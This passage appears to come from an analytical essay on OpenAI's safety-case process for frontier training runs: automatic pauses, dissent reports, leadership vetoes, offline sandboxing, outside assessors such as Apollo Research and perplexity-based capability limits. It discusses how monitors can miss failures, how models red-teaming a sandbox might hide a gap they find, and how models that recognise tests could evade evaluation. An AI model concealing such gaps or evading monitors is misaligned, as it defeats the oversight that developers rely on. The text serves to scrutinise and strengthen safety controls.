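The first item concerns how likely a failure is, and the other two are safeguards that have to work if one happens. The automatic pause is like the aquarium's cut-out. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, the run stops if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, so stopping it doesn't require a tired employee to decide at 3 a.m. that the alert is serious. The pause offers no protection against a failure that the monitor misses, because no alert is raised.

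The paper also describes how OpenAI would review the safety case. Another employee looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report with a separate risk estimate, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

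The last rule directly addresses the constancy premise. The dissent report helps with coverage, as a second list of failure modes would. Boeing's reviewers missed an unstated assumption in its battery assessment, and someone whose job is to attack the argument may be more likely to find that kind of assumption. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops.

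The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced a safety case process, and set out protections from training through to release. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment and other controls matter more once the model has wider access. OpenAI also concludes that frontier training should run without live internet access, and that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

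OpenAI comes closest to a firm output limit when it cuts the connection. To check the limit, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents that should be out of reach. These attacks can find gaps that people would miss, but they are a bounding case only if the attackers are at least as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain, and the next model may be more capable. A misaligned attacker could also find a gap and not report it, so some attacks should come from people or from models that developers have other reasons to trust.

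### Outside assessors and capability limits

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work should complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within the company for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
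2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the first three claims are true, the failure is probably absent or rare. The fourth matters if they are wrong, and it is the hardest to test because a record of detected attempts leaves out those the monitors missed. Testers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and check whether the monitors detect it, but a failure produced this way may be easier to detect than one that arose on its own.

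Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than letting OpenAI veto publication, but thezvi objects that they still fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

OpenAI has since proposed common rules for the industry. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor how the model works, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability increases. The proposal leaves open who would enforce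 the limits.

OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make an agent considerably more capable, and perhaps harder to monitor, without changing its perplexity. The other evaluations would have to detect the improvement, and models that recognise tests would be a problem here too.
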